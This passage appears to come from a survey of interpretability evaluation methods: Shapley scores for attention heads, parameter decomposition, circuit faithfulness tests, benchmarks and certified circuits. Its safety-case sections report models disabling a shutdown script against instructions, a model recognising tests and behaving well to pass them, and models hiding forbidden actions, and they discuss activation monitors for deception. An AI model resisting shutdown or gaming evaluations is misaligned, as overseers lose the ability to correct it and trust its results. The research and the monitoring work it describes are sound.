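Aghilar and colleagues applied the same idea to pairs of heads. An induction head and a duplicate-token head, both of which detect the repeated name, were purely redundant (0.226, with no synergy). Pairs of an induction head and a head that directs the name movers' attention were almost purely synergistic (0.383 synergy, 0.003 redundancy). This fits a circuit in which interchangeable detectors feed a later step. They had also predicted that heads with the same role would be mainly redundant, and they write that the results bear this out, but their own averages contradict this for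 the name movers, which have more synergy (0.272) than redundancy (0.165).

They also argue that ordinary patching misses some heads. For example, head 0 in layer 10 has a gain of −0.235 on its own but 0.783 in its best combination. However, their "patching" score measures the effect of restoring one head while the other nine stay ablated. This differs from ablating the head in the intact model, so the result doesn't show that a normal ablation would miss it.

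The both-needed case also violates an assumption of *MinShap* (2026), a Shapley variant designed for redundant features. The method assumes that if a component adds nothing to some set, it adds nothing to any larger set containing it. But a head that needs a partner adds nothing alone but does contribute when its partner is present. The paper warns that the assumption can fail for circuits with redundancy or strong interactions.

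Some recent scores use the Shapley name but are calculated without ablating the language model. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) ranks heads by a Shapley formula, but calculates it from the entropy of their attention patterns and ignores interactions among more than two heads. Such a score is an activation statistic and needs the same checks as variance. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) computes Shapley values for heads inside a separate classifier that predicts whether the language model's answer is right. These values show which heads the classifier relies on, but a head could be useful to the classifier without affecting the language model's answer.

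### Learning which parts can be removed

Parameter decomposition uses many ablations to find the components as well as to score them. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents. A small trained network gives each subcomponent a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1 on each input. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its *g* and 1, and penalises any change in the model's output. It also penalises high values of *g*, since otherwise the small network could give every subcomponent a 1.

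A causal importance of 0 therefore means that removing any amount of that subcomponent, together with any combination of the other unimportant ones, doesn't change the model's output. If two subcomponents add 1 and −1 to the same logit, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so both count as important. Both could have scored 0 under the weaker requirement that the output stays the same when all unimportant subcomponents are removed together.

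If heads can only be kept or fully removed, this rule gives both of the two heads a score of 1 when both are needed. When either is enough, it arbitrarily gives one head a 1 and the other a 0, since two zeros would allow the removal of both. A score of 0 can therefore mean that a head is unnecessary as long as its substitute stays, so it isn't evidence that the head is inactive.

The 2025 method recovered known mechanisms, but only in toy networks. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) introduced its successor and applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Besides random masks, they used adversarial masks, which gradient ascent adjusts to do as much damage as the importance scores allow. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use after training, and an average of 205 had non-zero importance at each token.

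Keeping only the subcomponents with non-zero importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level that the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Random masks gave a loss of 2.84. The adversarial results show how far "any combination" holds:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

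For comparison, zeroing all the model's weight matrices gives about 67. A longer search can thus find combinations of supposedly unimportant parts whose removal severely degrades the output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such searches isn't necessarily desirable. But a low causal importance here supports a claim about typical ablations, not all possible ones.

### Objections to Shapley values

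Most criticism of Shapley values concerns their use on a model's inputs rather than its components, but much of it applies to components too. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) object that Shapley values depend on the model's behaviour on inputs unlike those it was trained on. The same concern applies to a network with most of its heads removed, because its failures may reveal little about how the intact model works.

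One approach is to fill in the missing values with ones that are realistic given those still present. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) reports that a feature with no effect under intervention can then still receive credit. This rules out the approach for a score meant to predict the effects of interventions.

A better reply is to exclude the most damaged networks, as COAR and Held and Yang do. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues more generally that some sets of features should not count towards a feature's importance. The resulting scores no longer satisfy the Shapley axioms, but those axioms give no reason to expect accurate predictions. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for some yes-or-no functions, a feature that appears in no minimal explanation of the output can have a larger Shapley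 value than one that does appear in a minimal explanation.

Kumar and colleagues also object that the average has no definite meaning. Each contribution in it measures something specific, such as what head A adds when only heads B and C are present, but it is unclear why anyone would want the mean of these contributions. In their example, a model multiplies independent inputs, each with a mean of zero, and every input gets an equal share of the output, even if one is far larger than the rest.

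The Shapley value assigns credit by dividing the total performance into shares that add up to it, but those shares depend on how a researcher divides the network. Suppose either head A or head B is enough for full performance, so each gets 0.5. If the researcher instead counts B as two halves that only work together, A's share rises to 2/3 and each half of B gets 1/6, although the network is the same. Ablating A alone has no effect under either division.

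A researcher who wants to know what happens when one component fails should therefore ablate that component. COAR is better for predicting the effect of removing a random 5% of the network. Shapley values suit claims about shares of credit, as long as the researcher states the components, the replacement values and any limit on how much of the network could be removed at once.

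## Testing the top-ranked components as a group

Choosing the top *k* components from a ranking implies that together they account for a behaviour, which can't be established from single-component scores, even perfect ones. Suppose heads A, B and C carry the same information, so that restoring any one of them, or all three, recovers 2 logits. Head D carries different information and adds 1 logit. Ranking the heads by exact restoring patches puts A, B and C on top, but together they recover only 2 logits. Restoring A and D would recover 3 logits with one head fewer.

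Self-repair can also distort the ranking. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) used corrupting patches to score the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small. The backups scored higher (0.74 versus 0.14). When they also included runs that held later components at their original values, the name movers scored higher (1.16 versus 0.60).

### Two group tests

A researcher can test a circuit *C* by keeping only the circuit and ablating everything else, or by removing only the circuit. Write *M*(*C*) for the effect metric when only the circuit is intact, *M*(*N*) for the full model, *M*(∅) for the model with everything ablated and *M*(*N*∖*C*) for the model without the circuit. Then

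$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{M(C)-M(\varnothing)}{M(N)-M(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{removal effect} = \frac{M(N)-M(N\setminus C)}{M(N)-M(\varnothing)}$$

If the full model scores 3.5, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit alone 3.2, faithfulness is 2.7/3.0 = 0.9. If the model still scores 1.7 without the circuit, the removal effect is 1.8/3.0 = 0.6, so the rest of the model can produce 40% of the behaviour by itself. The two shares, 90% and 40%, add up to more than 100% because some components outside the circuit can do the same work as components inside it.

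Wang and colleagues judged their name-task circuit by faithfulness and two further criteria. A circuit is *complete* if it contains everything the model uses for the task, including backups. To check this, they removed the same components *K* from the circuit and from the full model, and compared the results:

$$\left|M(C\setminus K) - M(N\setminus K)\right|$$

The gap between the circuit and the full model should stay small when any subset *K* of the circuit is removed from both. Suppose either head A or head B is enough for 3 logits. A circuit containing only A is then perfectly faithful, but removing A leaves the circuit with 0 logits and the full model with 3, which shows that the circuit is missing the backup head B. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so checking them all is impractical.

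A circuit is *minimal* if it has no unnecessary components. Wang and colleagues count a component as necessary if removing it matters once some other part of the circuit has been removed. A circuit of heads A and B is minimal by that rule. If the rule were simply to remove one component from the otherwise intact circuit, both heads would look unnecessary, and no circuit in this example could be both complete and minimal.

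### How the ablation changes the result

The example above used mean ablation. Other replacement values could give the same circuit quite different scores:

| Replacement | Everything ablated | Circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.90 |
| Contrasting prompt | −3.5 | 2.1 | 0.80 |
| Zero | 0.0 | 3.9 | 1.11 |

When the ablation uses a contrasting prompt, ablating everything gives that prompt's answer, so the scale runs from −3.5 to 3.5 logits. The circuit's shortfall of 1.4 logits lowers faithfulness by 0.2 on that scale, but would lower it by almost 0.5 on the mean-ablation scale. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the ablation switches off heads that make the right answer less likely.

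*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, reports differences of this kind in the real name-task circuit. Wang and colleagues had mean-ablated whole heads at particular token positions and found that the circuit's average logit difference was 87% of the full model's. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections between heads instead, the median rose well above 100%, although this was the closer test of a circuit defined by its connections. Ablating at every position lowered the scores, and some combinations of choices gave results below 0%.

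The result also depends on whether averaging comes before or after dividing the circuit's score by the full model's. If the full model scores 4 and 1 on two prompts and the circuit scores 3 and 2, the average scores are equal, which gives 100%, but the average of the two ratios, 75% and 200%, is 137.5%. Miller and colleagues also found that the circuit matched the model much better on average than on individual prompts. A few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

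They argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. One of their test models was a tiny transformer compiled from a program that computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information and resampling preserves it, so the connection belongs in the circuit only under zero ablation. Three search algorithms that had seemed to make mistakes on this model recovered the circuit perfectly once the reference circuit was defined with the same kind of ablation as the search.

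### Statistical tests of published circuits

A few months later, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues tested six known circuits in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. Their three strictest tests were:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model each outscore the other on about half the prompts.
- **Independence:** after the circuit's removal, the remaining model's scores are statistically unrelated to the full model's.
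- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit changes its score more than removing a randomly added connection usually does.

Two circuits compiled from known programs passed all three tests. A copying circuit in a small transformer passed independence and minimality, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The two GPT-2 small circuits, one for the name task and one for comparing years, failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the name-task circuit and 50% of those in the year circuit without losing faithfulness. Both circuits were still more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many connections as the whole model.

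The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the full model but ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scores 0.01 logits below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores 2 logits above it on half the prompts and 2 below it on the rest passes. Passing the equivalence or independence test also means only that the test found no difference, which is more likely with fewer prompts.

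A large removal effect is also not enough to show that a circuit is good. When ablation used activations from contrasting prompts, removing either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model.

### The circuit benchmark

MIB, the benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, compares methods for finding circuits rather than comparing individual circuits. Its tasks are the name task, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, each used only on tasks it performs well.

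Each method has to supply circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards. The benchmark measures their faithfulness *f*(*k*), where *k* is the share of connections kept, using activations from contrasting prompts for everything else. It then summarises the curve in two ways:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task better, even if they outperform the full model. The circuit–model distance (CMD) increases with any departure from the full model, so 0 is best. CMD suits claims about how the model works, because omitting a component that lowers the model's performance makes the circuit less like the model.

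Both integrals give half their weight to circuits with more than half the connections. A method that recovers nothing until half the connections are included, and then improves steadily, has a CMD of 0.75. Random rankings score between 0.68 and 0.75.

The table shows CMD for some of the original methods and for two entries from a 2025 competition, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*:

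| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen, names | Qwen, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients, varying the inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients, varying the activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Competition: stable connections | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Competition: four methods combined | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

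Among the original methods, integrated gradients with varying inputs did best overall. In Qwen, exact patching did much worse than its approximations. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they ran exact patching on fewer prompts, since it is slow, and because it scores each connection separately. The second reason can't explain the whole gap, because attribution patching estimates the same separate effects and did much better. Noise from the smaller sample may therefore be the larger problem.

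Three teams entered eight methods in the competition's circuit track. One team resampled the prompts and dropped connections whose scores changed sign. This method's CMD was within 0.03 of the best original method's in eight of nine combinations of model and task. In the ninth, multiple choice in Llama, its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for attribution patching. Another team averaged the scores from four methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 on the name task in GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients with varying inputs. The averaged scores also had a CMD of 0.03. Circuits with an average faithfulness of 2.43 must differ from the full model's faithfulness of 1 by at least 1.43 on average, so the CPR and CMD results must come from different selections of connections.

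Among later papers, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP had the lowest CMD on three of five Llama-3.1 tasks and the second lowest on the other two. *Circuit Fingerprints* reports results comparable to those of attribution patching and integrated gradients. The software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) combines thirteen search algorithms with six diagnostics and matched baselines, which should make such comparisons easier to repeat.

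### Rankings trained on groups

Some newer methods use group tests to learn the ranking. JuntaLearner, from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, repeatedly draws sets of components, patches all the components in each set together, and makes those in sets with large effects more likely to be drawn again. It starts with large sets and gradually shrinks them. Another method, Matryoshka Attribution, trains by patching everything outside the set instead.

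On twelve combinations of model and task from MIB, Matryoshka Attribution had a higher CPR than JuntaLearner, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model's performance. JuntaLearner did much better on CMD, with 1 − CMD totaling 9.1 across the combinations, compared with 1.0 for Matryoshka Attribution.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured whether removing a circuit damages only the intended task. Their net score is the removal effect, capped at 1, minus the average damage to other tasks. The table shows averages over five tasks in each of three models, using attention heads only and giving small circuits more weight:

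| Ranking | Faithfulness | Removal | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of single heads, signed | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Exact patching of single heads, absolute size | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

Ranking heads by their exact single-head effects produced groups almost as good as JuntaLearner's, as long as the ranking kept the sign of each effect. Interactions between heads evidently did not ruin the ranking on these tasks. JuntaLearner had a clearer advantage in speed on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, where it took 14–16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching. Exact patching was faster on the two smaller models.

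In Qwen3-1.7B, signed integrated gradients matched the best methods on removal effect for four of the five tasks, but had a negative net score on three. Many of the same heads ranked highly for several tasks, so removing them harmed performance generally, which the removal effect alone does not show.

### Guarantees about circuits

A circuit's score on a sample of prompts may be high by luck, especially if the researcher watches the results come in and stops at a good moment. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, addresses this with confidence sequences. These are intervals that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, contain the true average at every sample size simultaneously. The simplest version has the half-width

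$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2n^2}$$

where *n* is the number of tests and δ is the allowed error probability, here 0.05. For *n* = 2,000 this gives 0.070, compared with 0.030 for an interval that allows only one look at the data. Another version adapts to the variance of the results and reached about 0.005 on the name task.

The guarantee covers the average of a bounded score over a stated distribution of prompts and interventions. It assumes the tests are random draws from that distribution, or that the analysis reweights them to match it. Asiaee restored name-task circuits of different sizes in runs on contrasting prompts, limiting recovery on each prompt to between 0 and 1. Average recovery was 0.964 for three heads, 0.959 for seven and 0.972 for thirteen. The intervals for three and seven heads are narrow but overlap, so they don't establish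 which of these two circuits recovers more.

The three heads are name movers. Their restored outputs already depend on the outputs of earlier heads, so these results don't show that the three heads can perform the task alone.

The type of interval can affect whether the data support a difference. Asiaee compared two ways of shrinking a digit classifier, merging neurons and dropping them at random. The two shrunken networks' agreement with the original differed by 0.033. The simple interval around that difference (±0.067) includes zero, but the adaptive one (±0.016) does not.

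The choice of interventions mattered more. Keeping the half of a layer's neurons with the highest variance gave 99.0% agreement when each test swapped about 10% of the kept activations with those from another image. With 50% swapped, agreement fell to 68.9%. Random halves scored 95.4% and 52.1% in the same two tests, so variance was useful for choosing this group, but certifying a group under mild swaps does not guarantee agreement under severe ones.

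Another risk is that the circuit depends on the particular examples used to find it. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, rerun a search algorithm on 1,000 random subsets of the examples. They include a component if it almost always appears in the circuit, exclude it if it almost never does, and otherwise leave it undecided and out of the certified circuit. If each example has probability *p* of deletion and a decision needs more than a share τ of the votes, the decisions survive any

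$$r = \left\lfloor\frac{\ln(1.5-\tau)}{\ln p}\right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or substitutions of examples, with 99.9% confidence. Their usual settings for image models, *p* = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, protect against one change. Protection against five would require deleting about 89% of the examples each time, so the search needs a large dataset.

On the name task in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit kept 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the connections, while the ordinary search needed 30%. Circuits for single image classes reached 94% accuracy on a difficult dataset where the full model reached 7%, but this gain is harder to interpret because each circuit was tested only on images of its own class. A circuit that always predicted that class would score 100%. The certificate covers only stability, so an algorithm that returned the same arbitrary components for every dataset would also be certified.

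*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a verification program instead of sampling to prove a bound on the difference between the circuit's output and the full network's for every input in a small region around given images. For a fixed image, a second guarantee covers every replacement value that the ablated components could take on inputs from a chosen region. The second result therefore doesn't depend on a single ablation value, but it holds only within that region and up to a stated tolerance.

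In four small image networks, only 9.5–46.5% of the circuits found by sampling stayed within the tolerance for every input in the region. All the verified circuits did, and they had slightly more components on average. Finding them took 3 to 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for sampling, and current verifiers can't handle large language models.

Hadad and colleagues also prove under what conditions pruning one component at a time gives a minimal circuit. In general, it can stop before the circuit is minimal. Suppose three components output *x*₂, *x*₁ and *x*₁, and the network combines them with exclusive-or to get *x*₂. Removing any one component changes the result, but removing both copies of *x*₁ does not.

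This can't happen if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues show that their two guarantees together have this property under certain conditions on the input regions and replacement values. Ordinary faithfulness scores may not have it. When Shi and colleagues removed connections from the name-task circuit one after another, its faithfulness sometimes rose and sometimes fell. They attribute this to components such as the heads that work against the right answer.

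## Deciding whether the evidence is strong enough for a safety case

Even a circuit that passes every group test doesn't show that a model is safe to use. Someone still has to argue from the measured effects to a conclusion about safety, and a safety case sets out that argument so that others can check it. A safety case has three parts. The *claim* is what the developer wants others to accept, such as "this model will not sabotage the code it writes". The *evidence* is what the developer has measured. The *argument* is the reasoning for why the evidence makes the claim likely, and it usually breaks the claim into smaller ones that are easier to test.

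Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has roughly this structure. The third of its eight main claims about misaligned models in high-stakes settings is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Four sub-claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the training that produced these models, and an alignment assessment. One listed limitation is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

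In a safety case, interpretability results would sit at the lowest level, as evidence for a sub-claim. It is easy to overstate what they support. Suppose ablating one head lowers a model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 60%. We would need further tests to conclude that this head implements refusal, or that monitoring it would reveal when the model is about to comply. There is no settled standard for which tests a safety case needs.

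### Three roles for interpretability

How good the evidence has to be depends on how much of the safety case would fail if it were wrong.

The least demanding role is **finding leads**, where an observation suggests what to test next. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives an example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Some models disabled a script that would have shut them down before they finished a set of maths problems, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. The team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused the model. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. This lead came from text rather than activations, but an importance score can supply leads in the same way. The conclusion rests on the follow-up experiment,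 so a wrong lead would only have wasted time.

Interpretability can also support other evidence. Before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's existing alignment tests found misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. A team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The behavioural tests were still the main evidence, but the intervention showed that the 0% result wasn't reliable on its own. An experiment like this needs random directions of the same length as controls, because any large enough disturbance might make a model behave badly.

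Imperfect tools can be useful in this role. According to Wiblin's introduction to a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help if other techniques fill the gaps. If the two rates multiply, the tools would miss 19% of the times a model uses a concept. Such tools may be acceptable as one safeguard among several, but they can't establish that a model never had a certain thought.

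The most demanding role for evidence is to be **the only support for a claim**, as in "the model has no hidden goal, because we searched its activations and found none". Few researchers currently defend this use. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) reports that Nanda doesn't expect any current line of research, including interpretability, to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence.

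### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose that researchers disclose their *identification assumptions*, the conditions that must hold before a measured effect supports a particular causal claim. They borrow the idea from econometrics, where a paper that claims a causal effect has to explain why the causal reading is legitimate. For example, a patch that changes the output is evidence that the model uses a direction only if the patch didn't work by activating a dormant path, which is what happens in the subspace patching illusion.

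Lin and Liu list assumptions that the usual measurements leave untested:

| Method | What researchers measure | What they also have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in the logit difference | The patch acts through a path the model normally uses, and the circuit includes every path that matters |
| Steering with SAE features | Change in behaviour | The features are the model's own units and don't split into smaller ones |
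| Learned alignments, such as DAS | How well patches match a hypothesis | The search found a real correspondence, not one that the optimiser created |
| Probing with ablation | Damage after removal | The information is in one place, and the ablation removed all of it |

There is already evidence against the assumption about SAE features. Lin and Liu cite Leask and colleagues, who found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model. Delisle and Tan's unstable feature rankings also cast doubt on the assumption.

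Under the proposed rule, researchers would state in the abstract whether their paper makes a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. They would list their assumptions, and the reasons to believe them, in a numbered section. For each core assumption, they would provide a test, an analysis of how the results change if the assumption fails, or a description of what finding would count against it. They would also have to discuss how their conclusions would change if an assumption failed. The rule wouldn't apply to papers that make only descriptive claims.

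To show that the rule is needed, Lin and Liu audited ten papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three more did so with caveats. An extension to 30 papers also found no dedicated sections, but it adds little because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue, and could hardly have found a section of the main text there. The evidence therefore comes mainly from the ten papers, which Lin and Liu chose deliberately and a single person coded.

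Lin and Liu also fault Wang and colleagues for not testing whether the name-task circuit was complete, but Wang and colleagues explicitly checked for completeness. They further fault them for never engaging with a concern that Makelov and colleagues raised, in a paper published a year later. A list of assumptions would make such checks easier to find. But it could also become boilerplate, as Lin and Liu acknowledge, so a safety reviewer would still need to see the tests themselves.

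### Matching the claim to the kind of evidence

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) focuses on how claims are worded. It uses a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, described in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). At the lowest level, *association*, a shop might notice that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. At the next level, *intervention*, the shop might change the price of toothpaste and see what happens to floss sales. The highest level, *counterfactual*, concerns what would have happened in a past case if something had been different, such as whether a particular customer would have bought floss if the toothpaste price had not changed.

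Joshi and colleagues apply the three levels to a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | Refusal is readable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
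| Counterfactual | Would a certain change have made the model refuse a request that it answered? | The change would have worked in that run | It would work on other requests |

Variance and probe accuracy belong to the first level, and ablation and patching to the second. A gradient score predicts a second-level result, which researchers can check only by running the intervention.

Joshi and colleagues also annotated 186 claims from 50 papers. For about half, the wording could suggest a stronger kind of evidence than the method provided. They judged the strength of each claim partly by its verb, counting "encodes" and "mediates" as strong, and they attribute the mismatch to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings. The result shows that readers could easily misunderstand these papers, but it doesn't mean that half of the claims are false.

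The difference between the upper two levels matters when effects vary across prompts. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 requests. After an ablation it still refuses 60, but 20 refusals have become answers and 20 answers have become refusals. The average effect is zero, although the ablation changed the outcome of 40 requests.

Joshi and colleagues regard most counterfactual claims as unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for claims about a component, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without an ablation, keeping any random sampling fixed. Claims about concepts, which include many of those that matter most for safety, are harder to verify. To check that a model would have refused if it hadn't believed it was in a test, a researcher has to remove that belief and nothing else, and it's rarely clear which change to the activations would do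 so.

### Judging by downstream results

Nanda, Engels and colleagues take the more pragmatic view that researchers should judge interpretability work by its results on *proxy tasks*, which are objective tasks that stand in for a real safety goal. Success on a good proxy would make the researcher more confident of progress towards that goal.

The team reached this position partly through its work on SAEs. For much of 2024 it judged SAEs by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations, and it now thinks this slowed its progress. It learned more from testing specific predictions, such as that classifiers built on a few SAE features would generalise better to new kinds of data, which mostly turned out to be false. On the pragmatic view, agreement between an importance score and an ablation would be worth little by itself. The score would also have to help with something, such as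 finding a hidden behaviour, and do so better than simpler methods.

The team also warns against relying on tiny models, and excludes GPT-2 small from the settings it considers robustly useful because findings from it may reflect quirks that don't carry over to frontier models. Many comparisons between importance scores and interventions used GPT-2 small. A developer making a safety case about a frontier model can reuse the methods from those comparisons, but has to measure the scores' accuracy again on that model.

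Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy justifies a broader conclusion only if that success rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* itself gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now", which could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The post proposes to keep looking for ways the proxy and the goal could diverge. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the post, criticizes this proposal for not specifying when or how to look, or who should do it.

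These objections matter more for a safety case than for choosing research projects. A poor proxy wastes months of a research team's time, but in a safety case it can justify deploying a dangerous model. Causal tests have the same problem, since an ablation on benchmark prompts doesn't show what happens on other prompts. Both approaches need tests that include the situations the claim is about.

### What a monitor has to show

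Some uses of interpretability need no causal claim about components. For example, the relevant evidence for a monitor that flags deception from activations is a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate on held-out cases. A feature that later layers ignore can still be an excellent detector if it is reliably active when the model deceives, so it wouldn't count against the monitor that ablating the feature has no effect.

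Shone and Dunlap (2026) evaluate detectors this way in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They chose single neurons in open models based on what activates each neuron and what it contributes to the output, without training on labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer who has labelled examples would need another reason to prefer the neurons.

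Suppose a monitor flags 97 of 100 held-out deceptive actions. With 95% confidence, it detects at least 92% of deceptive actions from the same source. If it also flags 1% of honest actions, and one action in 10,000 is deceptive, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every real detection. Whether this is good enough depends on how many alarms people can investigate.

The phrase "from the same source" is the weak point. If the test cases resemble the ones used to build the monitor, the 92% figure is weak evidence that it would catch a new kind of deception. A stricter test leaves out whole categories, for example by building the monitor on lies about facts and testing it on concealed changes to code. Causal evidence may help researchers predict which categories the monitor will transfer to, but the claim must rest on the detection rate for the omitted categories.

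### Current practice at Anthropic

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards this kind of work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift from trying to fully understand networks, by decomposing them into components, to research likely to affect safety work within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Monitors that read only text may therefore miss more, which increases the need for monitors that read activations.

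Another reason is the growing need to investigate misconduct by models, such as attacks on real computer systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Lindsey notes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" and which factors drove its decisions. A monitor's detection rate can't be used to identify those factors, because that is a causal problem.

Anthropic's safety documents use internal evidence, but interventions don't always support it, as one did in the steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a scoring system for Claude Mythos 5.2 based on internal readouts. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews the transcript of each automated audit, and a judge then rates the model's awareness of being tested from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readouts link the awareness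 to a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

The 43% figure is a causal claim by this definition, because it means that awareness shaped what the model did. But a judge who connects a readout to an action is inferring causation from the two occurring together. cheema argues that the system card gives little or no information about how much the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. Without an estimate of that effect, it's hard to know how far to discount the model's good results. Steering against the awareness and rerunning the same audits would provide an estimate, as it did for Sonnet 4.5.

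Behaviour outside these readouts still strongly influences the overall judgement. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about model behaviour during cybersecurity tests.

### A test of tools that read activations

Researchers at Anthropic have also tested whether internal readouts help to predict what causes a model's behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a pipeline called CHIVE, which works in four steps:

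1. Collect 30 responses from a model to each of tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations.
2. Have another AI model flag unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an AI agent run 5–15 experiments that edit the prompt and measure how often the behaviour then occurs.
4. Have an independent judge check how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but the code didn't use them as a maximum and minimum. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 responses.

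The experiments then served as questions for a second AI agent. It received the conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour substantially. An edit counted as a real cause if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as a false one if the change was 15 points or less. Some agents saw only the conversation. Others could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

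- **activation oracles**, which are models trained to answer questions about activations
- a **natural-language autoencoder**, which describes activations in words
- **SAEs**, which list the most active features with a description of each

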